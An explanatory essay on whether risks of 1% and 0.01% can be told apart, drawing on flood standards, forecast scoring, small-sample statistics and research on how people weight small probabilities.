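# Can anyone reliably tell a one percent risk from a one in ten thousand risk?

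## What does it mean to call a risk one percent or one in ten thousand?

Engineers, insurers and regulators describe a risk by the probability that some harm occurs and the size of the harm if it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long period. For the worst harms, such as a dam failure, a nuclear meltdown or a catastrophe that an AI system helps cause, the probability is usually small. People who agree that it is small may still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

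Suppose a flood would do €10 billion of damage to a city. If it has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is €100 million a year. If the chance is 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, the expected loss is €1 million a year. Higher dikes that remove the danger for €20 million a year are well worth the money at 1% but, if money is all that counts, not at 0.01%.

Governments have used both numbers as limits for flood risk. In the 1960s the United States based its national flood insurance on the flood with a 1% chance of happening each year. *100-Year flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010) describes this level as a compromise between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. The Dutch set a limit a hundred times lower for Central Holland, their most crowded region. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) recounts how, after a flood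 killed 1,800 people in 1953, a government committee weighed the cost of raising the region's dikes against the damage that higher dikes would prevent, and arrived at one in ten thousand per year. The two limits serve different purposes, since the American one determines who needs insurance, while the Dutch one, until new standards replaced it in 2017, determined how strong the dikes had to be.

People care about more than expected loss. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, compares a system with a 1% yearly chance of killing one person and a system with a 0.01% yearly chance of killing a hundred. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation of the second system's yearly toll is about ten times as large. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a limit that is harder to meet when this spread is larger, because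 the public minds one large disaster more than many small accidents.

### Odds and log-odds

A probability p runs from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. Odds express the same thing as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it does not, p/(1−p). So 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 10, the log-odds are 0 for an even chance, about −2 for 1% and about −4 for 0.01%.

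On the percentage scale, risks of 1% and 0.01% look close. They are 0.99 percentage points apart, as are 50% and 50.99%. In base-10 log-odds, however, the first gap is 2.0 and the second is 0.017. Yudkowsky (2016) makes the same point in *Bayes' rule* with a wider pair, noting that 1% and one in a million are about as far apart on the percentage scale as 11% and 10%.

The percentage scale is the right one for judging how much a reduction in risk is worth. Cutting the city's flood risk from 1% to 0.01% saves €99 million a year in expected damage, and so does cutting it from 50.99% to 50%. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence separates two estimates. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from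 50% to 50.99% takes a ratio of 1.04, which is very weak evidence, while moving from one in ten thousand to 1% takes a ratio of 101.

Coin flips can illustrate the difference between the two risks. The probability of seven heads in a row from a fair coin is 1 in 128, a little under 1%. The probability of thirteen in a row is 1 in 8,192, not far from one in ten thousand. The six extra heads make the longer run 64 times less likely. Both probabilities are easy to work out, which shows that a very small probability can still be well understood.

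### One percent over what period?

"A 1% risk" is incomplete without a period of time. If a harm has the same probability p each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one occurrence in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A risk of 1% a year comes to 26% over thirty years and 63% over a century, while a risk of 0.01% a year comes to 0.3% and 1% respectively.

A person who says "one percent" and means this century may completely agree with a person who says "one in ten thousand" and means this year. Some apparent disputes about small risks probably arise only because people have different time periods in mind, so it helps to compare the periods before looking for a deeper disagreement.

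People can easily overlook the period a risk covers, as they do with the term "100-year flood." The term means a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but many people take it to mean one flood per century, according to the Institute for Disaster Resilient Texas' *What "100-Year Floodplain" Actually Means*. LWDD, a drainage district in Florida, reports that hydrologists at the US Geological Survey are moving away from the phrase and toward statements such as a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage, which express the same risk over a period homeowners know.

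A risk figure also needs a unit of exposure. In an example from TU Delft, a car has a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. That means one death in a hundred years with 1,000 such cars on the road, and a hundred deaths every year with ten million, although no individual driver is worse off.

### Ranking risks and getting their levels right

Risk estimates can be good in two separate ways, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) define for medical models in *Calibration*. Discrimination means giving higher estimates to patients who go on to have the illness than to patients who do not. Calibration means that the estimates match the number of cases that occur, so among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should fall ill.

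An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A country has 10,000 earth dams and 10,000 concrete dams. Over a year, 100 earth dams and one concrete dam fail, so the failure rates are 1% and 0.01%. Two inspectors, Ada and Ben, had estimated each dam's chance of failing beforehand. Ada gave each earth dam 10% and each concrete dam 1%. Ben gave every dam 0.5%.

| | Actual failures | Failures Ada expected | Failures Ben expected |
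|---|---|---|---|
| Earth dams | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Concrete dams | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| All dams | 101 | 1,100 | 100 |

Ada has the order right but both levels wrong, by a factor of 10 for earth dams and 100 for concrete. Her forecasts are useful for deciding which dams to repair first, but not for checking whether concrete dams meet a safety limit of 0.1%, because she would fail all 10,000 of them when they pass comfortably. Ben is calibrated, since about 0.5% of the dams he put at 0.5% failed, but his forecasts are useless for choosing between dams. The mathematics of forecast scoring separates calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to tell higher risks from lower ones. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes a forecast like Ben's, which always repeats the overall frequency, as calibrated but without any discrimination.

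Real models fail the way Ada does. Van Calster and colleagues compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which researchers had checked against the records of two million British patients. They measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a formula ranks a random patient who falls ill above a random patient who stays well. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham, though slightly better at ranking, overestimated risk. If treatment started at an estimated risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A decision that depends on a fixed cutoff, as it does under some proposed limits on AI risk, requires accurate risk estimates as well as good ranking.

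Ben's 0.5% is a base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind have happened in the past. It is the natural starting point for a forecast and is surprisingly hard to improve on. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses the score of a forecaster who always predicts the historical frequency as the benchmark. If a model tends to adjust that frequency in the wrong direction, he recommends forecasting the frequency instead.

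For rare events, ignoring the base rate leads to very large errors. Yudkowsky gives the example of Chinese blood donors, of whom about 1 in 100,000 had HIV. The screening test was about 500 times as likely to come back positive for an infected donor as for a healthy one. Multiplying 1 in 100,000 by 500 gives 1 in 200, so a donor who tested positive still had only a roughly 0.5% chance of being infected. The base rate is higher among people who seek a test because they have reason to worry, so a positive result means a higher chance of infection for them. People have to choose which past cases count as "of the same kind", and most disagreement about unusual events is over that choice.

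### Three kinds of event

How much we should trust a small probability depends on how it was estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distinguish estimates based on past observations, on a reliable model of how the world works, and on personal judgment. These three sources correspond fairly well to three kinds of event.

Some harms happen so often that we can estimate their risk by counting them. According to the accident figures TU Delft gives for the Netherlands and Europe, mountain climbing kills about 1% of climbers a year, and traffic kills about 0.01% of young men. Anyone with access to the records can tell these two risks apart. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the dataset, which is close enough for an insurer and far smaller than the hundredfold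 difference between the two risks above.

Other events have never happened, but people can calculate their chances from things they can measure. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. There was no past frequency to use for this asteroid, so three monitoring systems, two in Europe and one at NASA, calculated the chance from its observed positions and the laws of motion. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that their first estimates were about 0.05% and within 20% of each other. At that level the three teams notified one another and checked the calculations before they posted the results. When the figure passed 1%, NASA had to alert other US agencies, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)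 had to alert other countries.

The estimated probability of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Five days later it was 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). The estimate fell because new observations had narrowed the range of paths the asteroid could be on, and almost none of the remaining paths met the Earth. The asteroid itself had not changed course. The 3.1% was the right estimate given what astronomers knew that day, since even for a physical event like this one, the probability described the state of their knowledge.

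Other events have neither a record of past cases nor a trustworthy model. Narayanan and Kapoor put human extinction caused by AI in this group. Forecasters have looked for comparable cases in the extinction of animal species and in the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on forecasting skill, has argued that even events as unusual as the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to broader classes with usable frequencies. His argument works better for political upheavals, which have happened many times, than for a technology that does not exist yet.

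### A probability for something that has never happened

When there is nothing to count or calculate, "1%" can only be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined this in terms of bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) restates his definition. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. At 1%, a ticket that pays a dollar is worth one cent to you. At 0.01%, it is worth a hundredth of a cent, which is less than any coin. *Interpretations of Probability* makes the related point that a prize divisible into only a hundred parts cannot separate very small probabilities from zero. Bets on the end of the world have another problem, since nobody would be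 around to collect. Some philosophers therefore ask only what price a person would consider fair.

De Finetti also wrote that probability does not exist. Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* that de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world. The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) takes a similar view of almost everything outside quantum physics in *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. He makes a partial exception for dice, lotteries, gas molecules and genetic inheritance, where it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability. He argues that estimates for weather, economics and catastrophes have no true value to approximate.

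A single number can also hide how little evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star, which supports a confidence of 1/6, and as many as four sides could have one, which makes 4/6 possible. Lohn suggests asking experts for all three figures. Their answers would show whether someone who says 1% has strong grounds for it or is mostly guessing, though they would not make the guess more accurate.

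Some probabilities are still better than others. De Finetti's rules require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other, and a consistent set can still be absurd. Spiegelhalter's preferred way to check probabilities against events is to group all the forecasts to which a forecaster gave the same number. If it rains on about 70% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts were sound, even though no single day can prove one right or wrong. A forecast of an unprecedented event can only be grouped with forecasts about other things, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill carries over. For example, a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens will land within the year. And a forecaster who says "one in ten thousand" must make a great many such forecasts before even one of the events is likely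 to happen.

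## How many outcomes would it take to show who is right?

Outcomes can show whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose two engineers, Hana and Lev, assess a large batch of new dams. The dams are alike and fail independently of one another. Hana gives each dam a 1% chance of failing in its first year, and Lev gives each 0.01%. Assume for now that one of them is exactly right.

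A dam that survives the year slightly favours Lev, who gave survival a probability of 0.9999, over Hana, who gave it 0.99. The likelihood ratio is 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. The ratios of independent outcomes multiply, so 300 survivals favour Lev by about 20 to 1. One failure favours Hana by 100 to 1, because she gave it a probability of 0.01 and Lev gave it 0.0001. It takes 463 survivals to offset that failure.

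| Dams observed | Failures | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Lev, 2.7 to 1 |
| 300 | 0 | Lev, 20 to 1 |
| 300 | 1 | Hana, 5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | Lev, 21,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Lev, 200 to 1 |

Odds of 20 to 1 can still arise by luck. If Hana is right, all 300 dams survive with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so about one time in twenty the evidence will point to the wrong engineer. Checking the results after every dam and stopping at a convenient moment does not make this much worse. If Hana is right, the chance that the evidence for Lev ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most one in twenty, however long anyone watches. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses the general form of this bound in its methods for comparing forecasters while outcomes are still arriving. An onlooker who began by thinking Hana twenty times as likely to be right as Lev would need more evidence, because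 300 survivals would only bring them to even odds.

### Confirming the smaller number

Three hundred survivals are strong evidence for Lev over Hana, but weak evidence that the risk is 0.01%. Suppose a third engineer, Mia, says 0.1%. The probability of 300 survivals is 74% on her figure and 97% on Lev's, so the evidence favors Lev over Mia by only 1.3 to 1. It supports Lev slightly less than it would support an engineer who said the dams cannot fail.

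Even without a list of rival forecasters, a record with no events puts an upper bound on the risk. By the usual convention, the bound is the largest risk that would still give such a record at least a 5% chance. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the risk after n trials without an event, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

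Three hundred trials without an event therefore put the upper bound on the risk at 1%, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. For a single dike, that means 30,000 years without a flood, during which neither the dike nor the sea can change. A dike with a risk of exactly 0.01% a year would probably fail this test, because it would flood three times on average in 30,000 years and have only a 5% chance of never flooding. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true risk of about 1 in 43,000 a year.

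So it takes a hundred times as many trials to support an estimate of 0.01% as to reject an estimate of 1%. Someone who says 0.01% may therefore look right for a very long time with little evidence for that figure, even though an estimate of 1% can be rejected fairly soon.

The rule of three gives a worst case, but people often want a best guess. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) after n trials without an event, which approximately minimises the largest expected error. In one of their examples, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis and then has no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, which doesn't help the hospital decide whether the new treatment improves on the old risk of 1%. Their formula gives 0.8%. The estimate is useful for comparing treatments, but it depends only on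 the number of trials. It reaches 0.01% after 4,000 trials without an event, and a dam with twice that risk would still have a 45% chance of the same record.

### What the usual scores reward

Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by a score averaged over many questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

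If the true risk q is 0.01% and Hana says f = 1%, her expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (f − q)², or about 0.0001 per question. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50.99% chance of landing heads loses exactly as much. On the log score, her expected loss is

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)),

which comes to 0.0095 nats. That is almost fifty times what the log score charges for the error about the coin, but it is still small.

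Differences this small are undetectable on an ordinary leaderboard. MacKay calculates that if two forecasters typically differ by 0.1 on each of 100 questions, their average Brier scores must differ by more than 0.02 before chance becomes an implausible explanation. Hana's hundredfold error, repeated on every question, worsens her average score by one two-hundredth of that. In two tournaments that MacKay took part in, the gap between first and third place was less than 0.01. Forecasters can therefore improve their rank more by studying close elections than by refining their estimates of rare risks.

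Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with much larger risks. A contest has 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. A second has no insight into the rare events but lowers the average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with an overall average of about 0.1.

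The Brier score can also rank a forecast higher when most people would consider it worse. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance, where a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than a forecast of 25%. Similarly, if the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0% beats any forecast above 2%. The paper concludes that the Brier score cannot be trusted to choose between two forecasts. That seems too strong, since the true probability still gets the best expected score and the problem arises only when both forecasts are wrong. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) argues that the choice of score depends on how the forecasts will be used. The log score, which responds to relative differences, may suit alarm systems where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

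*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for catastrophic risks. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so Lev's lead of 20 to 1 after 300 survivals is a lead of 3 nats. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that no test between two fully specified hypotheses is more powerful than one based on the likelihood ratio. The log score uses all the evidence in the outcomes, so a different score would not reduce the number of dams needed from 300 to 30.

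Its weakness is that a single mistake can ruin a forecaster's score. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. The mistake may also be in the recorded answer. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% in a set of questions whose answers came from an AI search tool. Suppose the organisers of a contest record the wrong answer to 1% of questions about events that each have a 0.01% chance. About 1.01% of the events will then seem to have happened. Hana will look almost perfectly calibrated, while Lev's correct forecasts will look about a hundred times too low.

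### Questions that share a cause or have little in common

The figure of 300 assumes that the dams fail independently. Suppose that all 300 stand in one earthquake zone, and that only a quake can destroy them, and it would destroy them all. If the quake has a 1% chance of striking this year, Hana is right about every dam. But the chance that all of them survive rises from 5% to 99%, and 300 survivals favour Lev by only 1.01 to 1, because the 300 dams amount to one trial. The outcome will also favour Lev in 99 years out of 100, although he is wrong.

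Real questions share causes too. Paleka and colleagues note that the 2024 US presidential election result affected many questions about 2025, and that a shock like the Covid-19 pandemic affects almost everything. A forecaster who treats one election result as certain will score very well if it happens and very badly otherwise, so the top of a leaderboard probably includes people who gambled on a shared cause and were lucky. Someone who gives every disaster a 0.01% chance makes a similar gamble, but is much more likely to look good in any given year.

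Few kinds of rare event supply hundreds of trials. Pooling different kinds gives more trials, but it can hide large errors. Ben, the inspector who gave every dam 0.5%, was calibrated overall, though his figure for the concrete dams was fifty times too high. Pooling can also make the better forecaster look worse. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 candidates. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them becomes pope. A better-informed observer might give five favourites 10% each and the others about 0.5%. If one of the favourites wins, this observer looks worse calibrated, because the success rate among the favourites is 20% rather than the forecast 10%.

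### Judging forecasters after a disaster

After a disaster, people tend to credit whoever gave it the highest probability. If one dam fails, Hana will look better than Lev, whether or not she was right about the risk, because she gave the failure a hundred times the probability he did. Someone who gave every dam a 50% chance of failing will look better than both.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast of a random quantity with a deliberately bad one that was always too high by 2.5 standard deviations. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecast and 6.96 for the bad one. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. They found the same reversal in data on US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best over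 all quarters did worse than a simpler one in the quarters with the weakest growth.

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks the warnings that came to nothing. The remedy is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome, as Spiegelhalter does.

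Simulated worlds make this easier. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) pause a city in an open-source version of the game SimCity and replay its future 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs estimates its true probability, so they can select rare events by probability before anyone makes a forecast. But 826 of their 3,000 questions were about events that did not happen in any replay. By the rule of three, each of those events has a probability below about 0.3%, and 1,000 replays are too few to tell whether it is 0.1%, 0.01% or zero. More replays would help, and 30,000 would take under an hour at about a tenth of a second per simulated decade. Nobody can rerun a real city, but an AI system can often take the same test many times.

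### Scores that concentrate on extremes

Proper weighted scores give extreme events more weight without rewarding alarmists. Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome does not work, because forecasters can then improve their expected score by shifting probability toward the outcomes with the most weight. For example, a forecast might give a probability for every possible value of a river's highest level next year. For each level above, say, five metres, a threshold-weighted score takes the squared error of the forecast probability that the river will exceed that level, then adds up these errors. Years without a flood are scored too, so false alarms make the score worse. When Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to their simulation, the good forecast again did better, scoring 0.018 against 0.575 (lower is better).

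Weighting the score does not make up for a lack of floods, however. If the river never passes five metres during the test, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above that level, and whoever put the least there wins. In simulations with 100 outcomes drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that some weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast with too light a tail as they raised the threshold. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that no proper score, weighted or not, can reliably separate the true distribution from one that is wrong far out in the tail. Outcomes there are so improbable that an error about them hardly changes the average score.

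They propose a separate check, called tail calibration, with two parts. The river should pass a high level about as often as the forecasts imply, and when it does, the size of the excess should match the forecasts too. Forecasts can pass the ordinary tests of calibration and still fail this one. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) reports such failures in three kinds of model for British wind speeds, including the most flexible. Penalising errors in the tail during training could improve the forecasts of extreme winds, but it made the forecasts of common winds worse.

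Tail calibration can therefore expose a model that forecasts well on ordinary days but badly in storms, which an average score may hide. However, testing it still requires data from storms. With one forecast a day, a wind speed that has a 0.01% daily chance should occur about three times in 82 years. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold rises toward the largest possible value, but anyone who applies it has to stop at a threshold that the data have exceeded.

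### When nobody would be left to count

Even a long record without human extinction may be no evidence of how high the risk is. If the risk were 1% a year, about 5% of civilisations like ours would survive 300 years, and at 0.01% about 97% would. But historians in every surviving civilisation would find 300 years without an extinction, whatever the risk had been, so one can argue that the record does not favour either number. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave observers.

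Philosophers disagree about how far the argument goes. John Leslie's counterexample is a prisoner who faces a firing squad and hears every marksman miss. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence of low risk. If survival counted as full evidence, the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed would put the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 100,000. That record would still be little help in estimating dangers from technology, most of which are less than a century old. Smaller disasters and near misses leave witnesses, but estimating extinction risk from them requires judging how often a small disaster leads to extinction.

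Karger and colleagues suggest reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on something that can be observed. Two teams of forecasters with good records each predict the other team's median estimate, and they learn within days how close they came. Karger and colleagues report that success at this task correlates with ordinary accuracy, at least on short-run questions. But if two teams share a mistaken belief about a risk that has never produced an outcome, both would get excellent scores.

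## Do people react differently to the two risks when they are told the numbers?

People can rarely tell from outcomes whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%, so most rely on a figure that somebody else worked out, such as one from a flood map or a patient leaflet. The figure is useful only if they respond to it, and in many experiments people's responses to different risks vary far less than the size of the difference would justify.

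Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told each participant one probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein's account in *Probability Neglect* (2002), the average premium people would pay for insurance was the same at 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It was also about the same at 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In each set, the highest probability is about a hundred times the lowest, so a premium equal to the expected loss would also differ by a factor of about a hundred. The highest probability in the second set, 1 in 650 (0.15%), lies between the two risks compared here.

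The participants might still have put the risks in the right order if they had been shown both. Sunstein's explanation is that a low probability is hard to judge alone. One in 100,000 and one in 10 million both sound small, but most educated people who see them together will know which is worse.

People still respond too little to the difference between two risks when they see both. Sunstein also collects studies in which the same people valued several risks. In one, they would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries. In an older survey about fatal risks, over 40% of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large change in the probability. Like Ada with her dams, people can often tell which of two risks is larger without having much idea how much larger it is.

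Familiar comparisons help people tell risks apart. Kunreuther and his co-authors compared the chemical plant with other dangers, such as dying in a car accident. People could then tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but only with fairly rich context, in the form of familiar situations placed along the probability scale. A mountain climber's yearly risk of death would be a suitable comparison for 1%, and a young man's yearly risk of dying in traffic for 0.01%. People may ignore a bare number. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for the probabilities. In another group, which received exact probabilities, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" when they explained their thinking.

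### Frightening outcomes

Probability seems to matter even less to people when the outcome is frightening. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people imagined a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing the money as to avoid a 1% chance. The median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at a 99% chance.

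Sunstein and Zeckhauser tried something similar with much smaller risks. They asked law students what they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer it might cause, the average was $241 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 for 1 in a million. With a gruesome description, the averages were $250 and $211. The groups were small, and the median in the gruesome version was higher for the smaller risk, so the exact amounts mean little. But even with the plain description, students would pay on average only about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large.

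All these answers were hypothetical. Sunstein expects markets to do better, because a few buyers who notice a difference can move the price for everyone else. He also points out that an individual may sensibly treat a risk of 1 in 500,000 as zero, but a regulator cannot, because that risk means about 400 cases among 200 million people.

### Probability weighting

Economists use a probability weighting function, w(p), to describe how much weight people give a stated probability p when they make a choice. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the weight is simply p. In prospect theory, the best-known alternative, people give small probabilities more weight than p and large ones less.

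Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the weights by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. A 1% chance of winning $200 is worth $2 on average, but the median student valued it at $10. To summarise the choices, they used the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, p^γ is 0.0603 and the denominator is 1.09, so the weight is 5.5%. For a 0.01% chance, p^γ is 0.00363 and the denominator is nearly 1, so the weight is 0.36%. The first probability is 100 times the second, but its weight is only about 15 times as large.

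Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, started from a pattern in people's preferences. A person who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 may also prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. Both choices offer twice the probability or three times the money. But the step from a coin toss to certainty feels large, and the step from one chance in a million to two feels like nothing. From this and some further assumptions he derived

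w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

With α at 0.65, a value he uses for illustration, doubling a chance of one in a million raises its weight by only about 20%. The function compresses small probabilities because it uses their logarithms. Going from 1% to 0.01% only doubles −ln p, from 4.6 to 9.2. Raised to the power 0.65, these become 2.70 and 4.23, so the weights are e^−2.70 and e^−4.23, or 6.7% and 1.4%.

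| | Weight of 1% | Weight of 0.01% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, losses | 4.0% | 0.17% | 23 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 5.5% | 0.36% | 15 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 6.7% | 1.4% | 4.6 |

The row for losses is the most relevant to accidents and disasters. Suppose someone might lose $10,000 and minds each dollar of loss equally. The expected loss is $100 at 1% and $1 at 0.01%. The weights for losses imply that this person would pay about $400 to remove the first risk and $17 to remove the second. Both amounts are too high, at about 4 times the expected loss for the larger risk and 17 times for the smaller.

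The column for 0.01% is guesswork, because the lowest probability Tversky and Kahneman tested was 1%, and they describe the fit as reasonably good only between 5% and 95%. Prelec drew his curve down to one in a million, but the estimates he compared it with also came mostly from larger probabilities. For gains, the two functions nearly agree at 1% but differ by a factor of four at 0.01%, where there were no data to choose between them. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", and a smooth curve of this kind cannot represent both responses.

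A decision weight describes how much a stated chance counts in a choice, not how likely the person thinks the outcome is. The student who values the gamble at $10 has just read that the chance is 1% and may believe it. That chance may still count for more in the choice because hoping for a prize is pleasant or because worrying about a loss is unpleasant. Someone who pays a high insurance premium therefore doesn't necessarily think a disaster is likely. People's own probability estimates have separate distortions, and betting prices can reflect both beliefs and weights.

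### Learning from experience

People often learn about a risk from experience rather than from a number. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared these two ways in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Half of their 100 participants read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

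In one problem, people chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3. The average payoffs are almost the same, 0.80 and 0.75. Among people who read the description, 64% chose the first option, compared with 12% of those who learned about the options by sampling outcomes. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. People who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn from samples often choose as if it were less likely.

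Small samples explain much of this. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who samples the first option seven times has an 84% chance of never seeing the 32, and may reasonably conclude that the option is worthless. The few people who do see the 32 see it far more often than its true probability would suggest. These differences cancel out on average across all participants, but most people still see a rare event less often than its probability implies.

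Experience helps even less with rarer events. After 15 trials, 86% of people would not have seen an event with a 1% chance, and 99.85% would not have seen one with a 0.01% chance, so the two risks would look identical to nearly everyone.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole description-experience gap. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that they do. In their analysis, people who learn from samples weight probabilities as prospect theory predicts, but apply those weights to the frequencies they saw. Others think people also process experienced outcomes differently, for instance by giving recent ones more weight. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) examined more than 70,000 choices in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found that small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even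 when they had almost eliminated sampling error. They also found signs of different weighting when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Fox and Hadar therefore seem to be right about most of the gap but not all of it. The dispute hardly matters for risks near 0.01%, because almost nobody gets a sample large enough to contain the event.

Experience can mislead people even when disasters are frequent enough to notice. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes a simulation in which participants could pay to protect buildings against earthquakes. When the protection worked, they saw little damage, decided that earthquakes were not very dangerous, and spent too little. When it did not work, they thought they had not bought enough, so they spent too much.

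### Overweighting and neglect

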